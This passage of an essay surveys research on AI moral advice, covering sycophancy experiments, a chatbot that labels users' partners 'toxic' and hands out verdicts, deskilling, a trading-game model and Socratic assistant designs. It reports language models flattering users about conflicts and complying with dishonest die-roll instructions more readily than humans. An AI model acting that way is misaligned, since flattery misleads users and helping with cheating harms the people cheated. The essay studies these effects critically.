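Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl reported an early experiment on this in their 2023 paper *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. They asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got arguments both for and against. More than 700 Americans then each read one of these arguments before answering a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody sacrifices one. People tended to agree with whichever argument they had read, even when they knew that a chatbot had written it. About four in five thought they would have given the same answer without reading it.

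This influence is a concern because chance determined which argument each person read, and most people did not notice its effect. Influence alone would not be a concern, since a good argument is a reason to change one's mind. The evidence is limited, though, because trolley problems are remote from ordinary life and the participants had not sought advice.

### How often people hand over a value judgment

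Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied what people ask AI for outside experiments. They took about 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, the AI company Anthropic's consumer chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations and the researchers saw only summaries. One model removed conversations with little bearing on the subject, such as requests for technical help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest for three risks, including the risk that users would hand their moral judgments to the AI.

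The table shows what counted as handing over a value judgment, with the rates that Anthropic published in its summary of the study.

| Rating | What the conversation looked like | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | The user sometimes asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say | about 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | The user regularly relies on the AI to settle what is right or wrong | about 1 in 210 |
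| Severe | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | about 1 in 2,100 |

The sister's midnight question would probably be mild. It would become severe if she brought every family decision to the chatbot and trusted no other moral guidance. Severe cases are rare, but at this rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 severe ones. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three risks, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

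The rates are approximate. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since it counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. The initial screening also excluded about a tenth of the conversations that should have been included.

When users did hand over moral judgments, they nearly always asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and seldom disputed the answer. Claude described partners as "toxic" or "narcissistic", divided blame into percentages and told people to leave. The most common kind of verdict was about someone's character, usually that of a person in the user's life who was not there to reply.

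Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm because transcripts rarely show what users valued beforehand. In the main sample, they found no clear case of someone adopting a value judgment that conflicted with their own values. They warn that such cases may still have occurred, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may not return to say so, and others may never notice that their views have changed.

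Their definition of harm also differs from the concern about lost deliberation. They count a judgment as distorted when it departs from the user's own values, which they hold each person has to discover for herself. If the sister really values her savings above her mother, a chatbot that agreed with her would not have distorted her judgment in this sense. Someone who shares Shiffrin's view would still want to know whether the sister had thought about her mother at all.

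Users seem to like these conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, Sharma and colleagues found that those with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have made value judgments or acted against their own values, often because they had come to regret it. People who rate conversations are not typical users, and the ratings apply to whole conversations, so it is unclear what they were approving of.

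The ratings matter because developers train chatbots partly on what people prefer. They often use a preference model, a program that scores possible replies by how well people would like them. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited an AI to take over a judgment or decision, generated several replies to each, and picked the replies that a preference model scored highest. Picking replies this way neither raised nor lowered the rate of replies that took over much of the judgment or decision. So training with such a model might not make the problem worse, but it would not correct it either.

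### Flattering advice about personal conflicts

A chatbot that gives a user a moral verdict could still be hard on them, but researchers are more worried about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users and approve of what they have done. For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in every post, but eleven leading language models approved of the writer's conduct in 51 per cent of cases on average.

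Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving AI for eight turns. The table compares people who received approval with those who received disapproval.

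| Experiment | Feeling of being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Neither a warm tone nor the label significantly changed these judgments. People trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much, which fits Krügel and colleagues' finding that knowing the source offers little protection. Participants also rated the approving replies as better and said they were more likely to return for advice. Some described the approving AI as "objective" or "fair" when it had only echoed their own view.

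When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approval. Approval may have discouraged some people from apologising, but disapproval may equally have persuaded some who otherwise would not have. The experiments had no neutral comparison to separate these effects. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies, but found that people often took them as quiet approval.

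Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 1,099 people talk to either a flattering AI or a more neutral one about a conflict with another person. They made the neutral AI by adding a second step that removed validating language from its replies. After one conversation, people who used the flattering AI did not blame the other person more than those who used the neutral AI, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

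The two results can both be right, because they concern different outcomes. The sister may understand how her brother sees things and still refuse to ring him. Together, the results support a narrower conclusion than the headlines about sycophancy suggest. The evidence is good that people are readier to apologise after an AI has criticised them than after it has agreed with them, but much weaker that flattery leaves them worse off than a balanced reply would.

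Readiness to apologise is also an imperfect sign of good judgment. A crowd of readers had already decided who was at fault in the imagined conflicts, but nobody knew who was at fault in the real ones, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. If the sister stopped paying because her brother was keeping the money, an AI that talked her into an apology would not have helped her.

### Telling a machine to cheat

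People who instruct an AI have already decided what they want, but they may not feel answerable for how it gets done. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) reports that Nils Köbis and colleagues argued in 2021 that AI can let people profit from dishonesty while keeping their distance from it. Köbis and a larger group then tested the idea in a series of experiments published in *Nature* in 2025.

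The experiments used a standard test of honesty. Participants see the result of a die roll and report it. Higher reported numbers earn more money, so participants can gain by lying. In the delegated versions, a machine made the report, and people instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote rules for what it should report for each number. Others chose the examples it would learn from, which could come from honest or dishonest people. The rest set its goal on a scale from accuracy to profit.

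About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Roughly three-quarters were honest when they wrote rules for the machine, fewer when they chose its training examples, and only 12 to 16 per cent when they set it a goal.

The most likely explanation is that someone who writes a rule such as "when the die shows 2, report 6" has to state the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit does not. Similarly, the sister would probably hesitate to type a false taxi fare into her office expenses, but she might tell an agent to "claim as much as possible" and not read the form.

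This is almost the reverse of what Shiffrin expects from vague language, though the comparison is an inference. She expects vague standards to encourage deliberation because the people who must comply with them have to work out what they require. When someone gives a machine a vague goal, the machine does the interpreting, so the vagueness doesn't encourage the person to deliberate.

The experiments measured cheating, not how responsible participants felt. Participants who set a goal may have felt less responsible for the lies that followed, or they may not have seen a setting slightly below full accuracy as a request to lie. To separate these explanations, researchers could show people the machine's false reports afterwards and ask who was to blame for them. The sums were also small, and no identifiable person lost money. People might cheat less if the victim were a customer they knew.

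Köbis and colleagues also compared machines with people as delegates. When someone gave fully dishonest instructions, human delegates often refused, but language models were much more likely to comply. Specific prohibitions in the models' instructions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. So even if a manager's own conscience is unaffected, replacing an assistant with an AI agent may remove someone who would have thought about her request and asked whether her figures were true.

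### Practice and moral skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor developed the idea of moral deskilling, the loss of moral skill through lack of practice, in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). She drew on sociologists who had studied how factory machines made craftsmen's skills less valuable. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Practical wisdom depends on moral skills such as noticing that someone needs help.
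2. People acquire and keep these skills by using them repeatedly and learning from the results.
3. A machine that makes the choices for them takes away occasions to do this.
4. So people who rely on such machines may lose the skills, or never acquire them.

Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, compares morality to flying. He says airlines could automate whole flights but use autopilot for the uneventful parts and leave take-off and landing to pilots, because those parts demand the most skill. Similarly, most people avoid stealing without much thought and save their effort for difficult choices.

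By this comparison, people would lose little by automating easy moral decisions. But they are unlikely to ask a chatbot about easy ones, such as whether the sister may steal. They want advice when a decision is painful or confusing, so they may be handing over the hard decisions, which correspond to the landing.

The comparison between moral skill and flying skill is weaker on feedback. A pilot who lands badly feels the bump, and her instructor can explain what went wrong. A woman who treats her brother unfairly may hear nothing from him for a year, and his silence could mean forgiveness or contempt. She can learn from what she did only if she finds out how it looked to him. Her moral skill may therefore depend less on how many decisions she makes than on whether she talks to the people they affect.

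A flattering chatbot could discourage people from talking to someone close to them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal situation with a flattering or a neutral AI, then asked about a friend, partner or relative they would normally consult. The flattered group felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough, and they expected to need more effort to make that person understand them. Both differences were small (0.26 and 0.18 standard deviations), and the experiment did not measure whether anyone decided against talking to that person.

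Sharma and colleagues think losing a skill matters when the skill was essential to seeing the world accurately or acting on one's values. They point out that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars, but has satellite navigation, is not obviously worse off. Moral judgment seems essential in this way, since without it the sister could not tell a fair suggestion about her mother from a callous one.

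The third premise of Vallor's argument is the most doubtful, because it assumes that people would otherwise have used their judgment. If the sister would otherwise have stopped thinking about the quarrel, the chatbot has not deprived her of any practice. It might give her some by asking how her mother pays the bills. Designers have proposed Socratic assistants meant to provide such practice. Vallor considered the effect of new technology on moral skill ambiguous, which is why her title mentions upskilling.

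### What researchers have measured over time

Deskilling happens gradually, so experiments with a single conversation cannot detect it. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) found 937 papers on how digital technology might harm thinking in general. Of these, 584 reported empirical research, but only 21 of those were about AI, and they relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. The typical study in the whole collection looked at about 100 people at a single point in time.

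These papers cover abilities such as attention, memory and critical thinking, so they offer at most indirect evidence about moral skill. Žnidarič and colleagues looked only for papers on harm and did not grade their quality, so the review cannot show whether technology does more harm than good. They describe the idea that AI erodes complex thinking as a hypothesis. As a reason for caution, they note that large reviews of the evidence on an earlier scare, "digital dementia", have found the fear greatly exaggerated.

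Ibrahim and colleagues provide better evidence about change over time, though their study covered only three weeks. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics on which blind approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone.

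At the end, the flattered group scored almost exactly the same as the neutral group on intellectual humility, roughly the readiness to accept that one might be wrong. They also did not rate themselves more favourably against the average person. But they had become nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to close friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, although they spent as much time with others as before.

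Three weeks of flattery from the AI changed where people wanted to go for advice but had no measurable effect on their humility. This is some evidence against rapid damage to character. It doesn't rule out deskilling, because humility is only one part of good judgment and nobody tested how well the participants could judge a new conflict without the AI. A habit of asking AI for advice might also take years to weaken their judgment.

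A study that could confirm Vallor's argument would follow, say, newly promoted managers for a year. All of them would receive an AI summary of the facts in each staff dispute, and a randomly chosen half would also receive the AI's verdict. Every manager would judge unfamiliar disputes without help at the start, middle and end of the year. Some of these disputes would contain an important detail that is easy to miss, such as a complainant's fear of losing her visa. Assessors who didn't know which group each manager was in would record whether the manager noticed the detail and how well she explained her decision.

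If the managers who received verdicts fell behind, that would be evidence of deskilling. But they might just have made less effort in the test, so the researchers should pay for careful answers. The researchers should also stop providing verdicts and retest everyone some months later, because a quick recovery would suggest that the managers were out of practice rather than unable to judge.

For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, the study would need about 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*² people in each group, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. If *d* is 0.2, close to the shift in advice-seeking that Ibrahim and colleagues found, each group needs 392 people. About 16 per cent of their AI users dropped out within three weeks, so a year-long study should start with well over 470 in each group. Even then, a finding of no difference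 would apply to adults who already had some moral skill, and would be weak evidence about teenagers who grow up with the AI.

### When moral AI rewards selfish people

Ao and Wu describe another way AI could affect morality, without making anyone's judgment worse. In their mathematical model, an AI that keeps its users honest makes honest people rarer over time. The model uses no data on real users, and they say it does not describe moral preferences eroding within a person.

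In this example, traders meet in random pairs and make one deal through AI agents. Each can deal honestly or cheat. The table shows a trader's earnings, using Ao and Wu's illustrative numbers.

| | The other trader is honest | The other trader cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Deal honestly | 3 | 0 |
| Cheat | 5 | 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating, whatever the other does, though both would earn more if both were honest. Selfish traders care only about their earnings, so they cheat. The others are conditional cooperators, who also get satisfaction worth 3 when both sides deal honestly. An honest deal is then worth 6 to them, more than the 5 they could get by cheating an honest partner. But nobody can see which type a partner is, and with these numbers cooperators deal honestly only if at least half of all traders are cooperators. If only 40 per cent are, everyone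 cheats and earns 1.

Now suppose each trader can choose between an ordinary AI, which can deal honestly or cheat, and a "moral" AI, which cannot cheat. Both are free, and partners can see which one a trader has chosen. A cooperator with an ordinary AI who meets someone with a moral AI knows the other side will be honest, and so deals honestly too. This lets two cooperators trust each other when they otherwise could not.

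The moral AI also exposes its user to selfish traders, who keep the ordinary AI and cheat her. Let *x* be the share of cooperators. If nobody else has the moral AI, a cooperator who adopts it gains 6 − 1 = 5 when she meets another cooperator and loses 1 − 0 = 1 when she meets a selfish trader. Adopting it is worthwhile when 5*x* > 1 − *x*, which means *x* must be more than one-sixth.

When 40 per cent of traders are cooperators, the model predicts that 70 per cent of those cooperators will choose the moral AI. The rest keep the ordinary one, which still lets them deal honestly with moral-AI users while protecting themselves against cheats. Average earnings are 1.20 for cooperators with the moral AI, 1.56 for cooperators without it and 2.12 for selfish traders. Everyone earns more than before, but selfish traders gain the most.

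Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common. Selfish traders therefore multiply, and fewer cooperators find the moral AI worth using. The share of cooperators falls from 40 per cent to one-sixth, or about 17 per cent, and stops there. By then nobody uses the moral AI, and everyone cheats and earns 1 again. Without the moral AI, the share would have stayed at 40 per cent, since both types were earning the same.

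Two changes to the assumptions slightly alter where the decline in cooperators stops. If traders can see a partner's AI only 80 per cent of the time, the moral AI is less useful and the decline stops earlier, with cooperators at about 21 per cent. If the moral AI fails to bind its user 10 per cent of the time, she can occasionally protect herself, so it stays attractive for longer and the share of cooperators falls to about 16 per cent.

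Letting traders refuse a deal makes a bigger difference. If everyone refuses to deal with users of the ordinary AI, selfish traders have to adopt the moral one to do any business. Both types then earn 3, and neither spreads at the other's expense. But the model can also produce outcomes in which selfish traders still come out ahead.

The model leaves out reputations, repeat customers, and the fact that people in real markets can often refuse a deal. It also leaves out how selfishness would spread. This might happen through upbringing or through imitation of successful people, and would probably take much longer than a generation of AI products lasts. The warning based on this model applies most directly to markets where strangers deal once and only some of them accept a restriction on cheating. Researchers would need to test it there by recording which AI agents people chose, whether the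 users of restricted agents earned less than the people they dealt with, and whether newcomers then copied the higher earners.

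## Designing systems that support moral reasoning

The "moral" trading agents in Ao and Wu's model stop their users from cheating, but they do not help anyone work out what is fair. Several philosophers have proposed AI systems that would help people do this. The proposals differ mainly in how much of the thinking they leave to the person, and the difference is easiest to see when each is applied to the same decision.

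A nurse arriving for her morning shift finds that a colleague gave a patient twice the prescribed dose of a sedative during the night. The patient slept late and came to no harm. The colleague, who is her friend, was near the end of a 13-hour shift and already has a formal warning. He asks her not to report it. The hospital wants staff to report errors so that it can prevent them, but managers have also used the reports to discipline people.

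### An advisor that applies her values

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, propose software that would gather the relevant facts, apply moral criteria the user has set, and recommend the option that best meets them. Their premise is that people often fall short of their own standards. Someone who cares about hens can't investigate every farm while shopping, so she may choose her eggs by the picture on the box.

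The artificial moral advisor is modelled on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, the advisor would start from its user's values. Users would not need a moral theory, because the software could ask what they thought was right in various situations and work out rules from their answers. They could also choose a version set up by, say, Catholic experts.

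Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the advisor could rank the options, but they give no formula. A weighted sum is the simplest possibility. Suppose the nurse's earlier answers show that she cares about patient safety and loyalty, and the advisor scores each option out of 10 on both values (the scores are invented for this example).

| Option | Patient safety | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Report the error herself | 9 | 2 |
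| Ask him to report it, and do so herself if he refuses | 8 | 6 |
| Say nothing | 2 | 9 |

If safety has weight *w* and loyalty has weight 1 − *w*, the options' totals are 2 + 7*w*, 6 + 2*w* and 9 − 7*w*. When *w* is 0.6, the totals are 6.2, 7.2 and 4.8. Because this calculation determines the recommendation, the exchange is short. The nurse describes what happened, the screen displays a suggestion to ask her friend to report the error, and she accepts or rejects the advice.

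But the advisor recommends silence whenever *w* is below one-third. A nurse who habitually protects her friends would get the machine's support and might become surer that she was right. Lara and Deckers (2019) make this objection in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, arguing that once a user has entered her values, such a system recommends whatever fits them and does not encourage her to question them.

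Giubilini and Savulescu have two replies. They would build in "moral filters" against advice such as killing or stealing, though advice to stay silent about a harmless overdose would probably pass. They also expect the advice to sometimes surprise people and make them think again. If the advisor told a committed utilitarian to give away most of his income, he might decide to give more than he does now, or he might decide that he was not a utilitarian. This second reply works when the advice conflicts with what the user already feels. It does not help the nurse who wants to stay silent and is advised to do so, and the advisor would then entrench her mistake. They also mention that the advisor could suggest alternative values. That would help her, but the software would then be doing more than applying the values she gave it.

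The nurse may not have settled values to enter. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, draw on moral psychology to argue that people weigh their values differently from one situation to the next, and that this is often a useful response to circumstances. She might give safety a weight of 0.4 on a quiet Sunday and 0.3 with her friend standing in front of her, which is enough to change the recommendation. Giubilini and Savulescu would see the second figure as a lapse. Liu and colleagues doubt that she could ever enter her true values free of bias, even on Sunday. They also point out that she might ignore the advisor or ask someone else, so nobody should assume she will passively obey it.

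### An assistant that questions her

Lara and Deckers would have the nurse answer first. Their Socratic assistant would then question her answer and expose weak arguments, but leave the decision to her.

She types that she will say nothing, because nobody was hurt and she does not want a friend to lose his job. The assistant gives no opinion, but shows her that the ward has had two similar errors this year and asks whether "nobody was hurt" means that the mistake was harmless or that the patient was lucky. It asks whether she would stay silent for a colleague she disliked. She admits she would not, so it asks what justifies the difference. It tells her that hospital policy and most people's opinion are against her, and that ethicists disagree about how far loyalty can excuse silence. It also reminds her that she has slept only four hours. She decides to ask her friend to report the error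 today, and to do it herself if he refuses. The assistant helps her plan what to say to him.

This invented exchange uses all six functions that Lara and Deckers list: checking facts, clarifying concepts, testing logic, comparing a judgment with ethical debate and common opinion, warning of conditions that impair judgment, and advising on how to carry out a decision.

The nurse reaches the same decision as she did with the advisor, but can now explain it to her friend. Lara and Deckers complain that if an artificial moral advisor stopped working, its user might decide no better than she did before she had it. Lara (2021) generalises this point in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, arguing that the technology should increase people's capacity to decide for themselves by reflecting, rather than try to influence their behaviour directly.

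Socratic questioning may feel cold. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) compared several personas for AI moral assistants and found that the Socratic one was strong on reasoning but poor at responding to emotion. It recommends a warmer default that uses Socratic questions only when users ask to explore their values, and never when someone's safety is at risk. For example, if a patient is hard to wake, the assistant should tell the nurse to call a doctor before discussing what "hurt" means.

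### Help before and during the decision

In both exchanges the nurse gets help when she is already under pressure. In *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) call this on-the-spot assistance and distinguish it from preparatory assistance, which a person receives before she considers the question. They write mainly about what people buy and eat, but the distinction applies equally well on a hospital ward.

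To help the nurse prepare, the system could have given her some invented cases a month earlier. Her answers might show that she would report a stranger for a mistake she would forgive in a friend, and she would have time to decide whether she approved of that. The system could also train her to recognise what other people are feeling. While she was deciding, it could remind her of facts she usually considers important, or check a tentative decision against her other commitments.

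Preparatory help leaves more of the decision to her, because there is no output to follow when she finds the overdose. She also keeps whatever she learned if the system is down. But she can practise only on cases that somebody has thought of, while on-the-spot help can use the details of the actual case, such as the earlier errors on the ward. A hospital might reasonably want both.

To be personal, either kind of system needs a record of the nurse's moral views. O'Neill and colleagues warn that employers, landlords and divorce lawyers would all like to see such records. A hospital, for example, would want to know which nurses cover for their friends. Her employer is a poor choice to hold the data, because if she suspects that her manager can read her practice answers, she will probably give the approved ones and learn nothing.

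### When help steers her or replaces her reasons

Questions can steer people as much as answers can. The nurse will think about patients if the assistant first asks about the earlier errors, and about her friend if it first asks how he would pay his rent. She may believe she reached her conclusion alone, whereas if the assistant had given her a verdict, she would have known it came from the machine. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) suggests that language models may be more persuasive because they can draw people into reflection.

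Lara and Deckers reply that designers should keep the assistant from favouring particular values or ethical theories, and that the user should have the first and the last word. Giving the user the first and last word is useful, but keeping the assistant neutral is hard, because nobody can choose a question without some idea of what matters. O'Neill and colleagues add that designers influence any assistant through hundreds of choices, including the order in which it presents information, and that users probably can't detect this influence. The hospital could measure some of it by reversing the order of the questions for a random half of its staff in practice cases and checking whether the two halves reach different decisions.

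People may also accept a sound conclusion without having adequate reasons for it. O'Neill and colleagues imagine that Flora's grandmother has cooked her a meat dish. Flora's assistant advises her to eat it, and she eats it only because of that advice. Even if eating it was right, she has not recognised that accepting the meal would show respect for her grandmother's effort, and she will be no better at deciding the next time someone cooks for her.

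Designers could have the system explain its advice, but O'Neill and colleagues doubt that a complex system could accurately report what led to its recommendation. Even a good explanation may not be what persuades the user. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes an experiment on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. Participants received advice for or against the sacrifice, with or without an argument, and the advice was attributed to either ChatGPT or an unspecified "moral advisor". It influenced their judgments whether or not it included an argument.

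Reasons on a screen do not show that the person used them. Hills's account of moral understanding suggests a better check, which is to change the case slightly and ask what the person would do. For example, if a nurse decided to report an error because it might happen again, she should be able to say whether she would still report it if the hospital had removed the cause.

### Judging before the system does

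A designer who wants people to think can make them answer before they see any advice. Early evidence for this comes from *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals by swapping ingredients. A simulated AI suggested swaps and was sometimes wrong. Some people had to choose before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation immediately.

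People disliked being made to think, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on wrong advice. The designs were also more helpful to people who like effortful thinking, so the people who most need them may benefit least. A meal's carbohydrate count also gives people something definite to check a suggestion against, whereas the nurse has no similar way to check how much loyalty she owes her friend.

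Ethics teachers used a version of this design long before language models. Lara and Deckers describe a program about Dax Cowart, a severely burned man who insisted that doctors stop treating him. The program repeatedly asked students whether the doctors should let him die. Between questions, it showed them interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer, so students had to commit to an answer and then hear from someone who might change their minds.

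People who have already made a moral judgment may still abandon it if the system then argues against them. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), people judged two trolley dilemmas and then watched a video of ChatGPT producing an argument against whatever they had chosen. The researchers had prepared an argument for each side, so the AI was not responding to a mistake in anyone's reasoning. Because everyone judged first, the study cannot show whether judging first makes people less likely to give way. A changed answer would not prove deference either, since the person may have heard a consideration she had missed. A system could help distinguish deference from persuasion by saving a user's first answer with her reasons, and asking her afterwards which reason had failed.

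### Reasons on both sides

O'Neill and colleagues suggest that an assistant could give Flora arguments for eating meat, for becoming a vegetarian and for becoming a vegan. The nurse's screen might similarly list three reasons to report the error: other patients are at risk, the hospital can learn from it, and the patient has a claim to know. It might also list reasons not to report it, such as the risk to her friend's job, the managers' habit of punishing people, and the danger that frightened staff will hide their next mistakes.

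Listing reasons on both sides would avoid the one-sided advice that swayed people in the trolley experiments, but those experiments did not test this approach, because nobody read both sides before answering. Two lists of equal length can also make a question look evenly balanced when it is not. If the nurse's friend had stolen the sedative, three reasons for silence would make silence seem more defensible than it was. She should be able to strike out a bad reason or add a missing one, which would also require her to do some of the weighing.

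### One fact she has missed

A system can also point out a fact without advising her what to do. Suppose it shows her that the sedative comes in two strengths, in nearly identical vials on the same shelf, and that both earlier errors involved confusing the two. The nurse had been thinking about her friend and a patient who was fine. Now she also has to think about the next patient, and she can report the error in a way that puts less of the blame on her friend.

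To find this fact, the software would have to infer a common cause from three separate errors. Philosophers call this abductive reasoning, or inference to the best explanation, and *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) argues that researchers have overlooked its importance in moral judgment. Current models might not do it reliably, because a ward's records are full of irrelevant details. Such details misled several of the models that Kilov and colleagues tested.

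Flagging a fact leaves the moral question open. If the earlier predictions about displacement are right, this should make the nurse more likely to reason for herself. She may still take a flag as a hint, especially if the software flags only reasons to report. If it flags ten facts in every case, she will soon stop reading them. One or two facts with a link to the record would be easier to use, and she could check them.

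### Declining to give a verdict

The best recent evidence on design comes from a randomized trial of a chatbot that does not take sides. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss public broadcasting funds, work requirements for Medicaid, or police use of live facial recognition. For seven minutes before the discussion, some participants answered a chatbot's questions about what they thought, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others wrote answers to similar questions on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

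The groups then held a text discussion without the chatbot, and a language model scored each relevant message on features such as how well it justified its claims and whether it respected counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen chatbot group would outscore a randomly chosen video group about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The gain came from groups whose members disagreed about the policy. Since the writing groups scored barely higher than the video groups, the conversation with the chatbot seems to have mattered more than the questions alone.

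This study comes closer to measuring moral reasoning than the trolley experiments do, because it scored how people argued rather than which side they took. Google's Gemma 4 both ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so its scores may be biased towards the style of argument it had encouraged. Li and colleagues checked the scores against another model and human readers on a sample of 108 messages, and report good agreement. The study also measured how well people argue in a group, which is different from how well they decide alone about a friend.

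The trial also has some bearing on steering, because it shows that a system can change people's opinions without offering one. People who talked to the chatbot tended to change their opinions during that conversation, while the others changed theirs after talking to the group. The chatbot had instructions to stay neutral, and its users may have changed their minds because they reflected well.

Li and colleagues also explain why the wording of a question matters. People who reflect alone often rehearse arguments for what they already think. Earlier research found that asking people to explain step by step how a policy would work made their views less extreme, but asking for their reasons did not. The assistant might therefore do better to ask the nurse what will happen on the ward if nobody reports the error than to ask why she wants to stay silent.

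Sharma and colleagues' study of chatbot conversations suggests that many users would prefer a verdict, but users' preferences are a poor guide to what helps them. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) compared live advice from a language model and from another person on decisions about helping others. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither adviser changed what they did when money was at stake. A hospital that judged its assistant by staff ratings could end up with a popular system that had no effect, or could reject one that worked if Buçinca's result holds for moral questions.

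### Delegating small tasks to save judgment for hard ones

All these designs require more effort from people, which a nurse with eleven other patients may not be able to give. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, treat judgment as a limited resource that tiredness and overload use up and rest restores. They discuss systems whose workings users can't see, mostly in war, and by default they would not use them. In their view, a commander should hand a task to such a system only if she would otherwise run out of the judgment she needs for her other decisions, and only after considering whether simpler software or other people could do it. For example, she might let a system intercept incoming missiles so that she can think properly about strikes that could kill people.

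The same reasoning would apply to the ward manager who receives the nurse's report. Suppose she has 100 units of judgment a day. Incident reports take 60, staffing takes 30, and deciding what to do about the nurse's friend takes 25, for a total of 115, which is more than she has. If software sorts the incident reports by type and saves her 20, she needs only 95 and can give the friend's case its full 25. On a day when all her work, including the sorting, takes only 90, she should do the sorting herself.

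Wood and Rebera use a similar imaginary meter as a check. Someone who has delegated a task should finish the day with almost no judgment left, or else she delegated too much. This is a useful warning against delegating out of habit, but a risky target. A manager who plans to finish the day with the meter at 5 has nothing in reserve for an emergency at six o'clock. Nobody can measure how much judgment they have left, and tired people are often bad at noticing how tired they are. The argument is philosophical, and Wood and Rebera do not test it.

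They also admit that because it makes sense to first delegate the task that frees the most judgment, a person may delegate the same task every time and lose the skill of doing it. They know of no sure remedy, though they hope that people who reflect on their own abilities will notice the decline. For the manager, that task is sorting reports. Had she sorted them herself, she might have noticed that three errors on different nights involved similar vials. She could keep the skill by sorting the reports herself one day a week, but her work that day would again come to 115, so the hospital would have to relieve her of some other work.

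### Conditions for support

A system supports moral reasoning, in Lara's sense, if it leaves people better able to decide for themselves. The designs above suggest several conditions for this, but researchers have tested few of them.

| Condition | Tested or only argued? |
|---|---|
| The person answers before she sees any advice | Tested on choices about food, where it reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. Only argued for moral decisions. |
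| The system asks questions and gives no verdict | Tested by Li and colleagues on policy discussions in groups. Only argued for personal dilemmas. |
| The system gives reasons on more than one side, and the person can change the list | Only argued. |
| The system points out a missed fact that the person can check | Only argued. |
| The person can apply the reasons to a slightly different case | Only argued. The 2025 trolley experiment shows why supplying an argument is not enough. |
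| Someone measures whether the order of the questions changes decisions | Only argued. |
| People regularly do the delegated tasks themselves | Only argued. Wood and Rebera offer no sure remedy for a skill that people always delegate first. |
| The person reasons better later, without the system | Tested only over a few minutes and on the same topic, in Li and colleagues' group discussions. |

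## A worked decision on hardship waivers

Most of the conditions for supporting moral reasoning are untested, so an office that wants to meet them has to rely partly on arithmetic and partly on its own tests. The housing office and its figures are invented, but a real office would have to do the same calculations.

The office receives 12,000 requests a year to cancel rent arrears for hardship. Six officials decide them, each with 1,500 hours a year for the work. Together they have 9,000 hours, or 45 minutes per request.

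### Where the saved time goes

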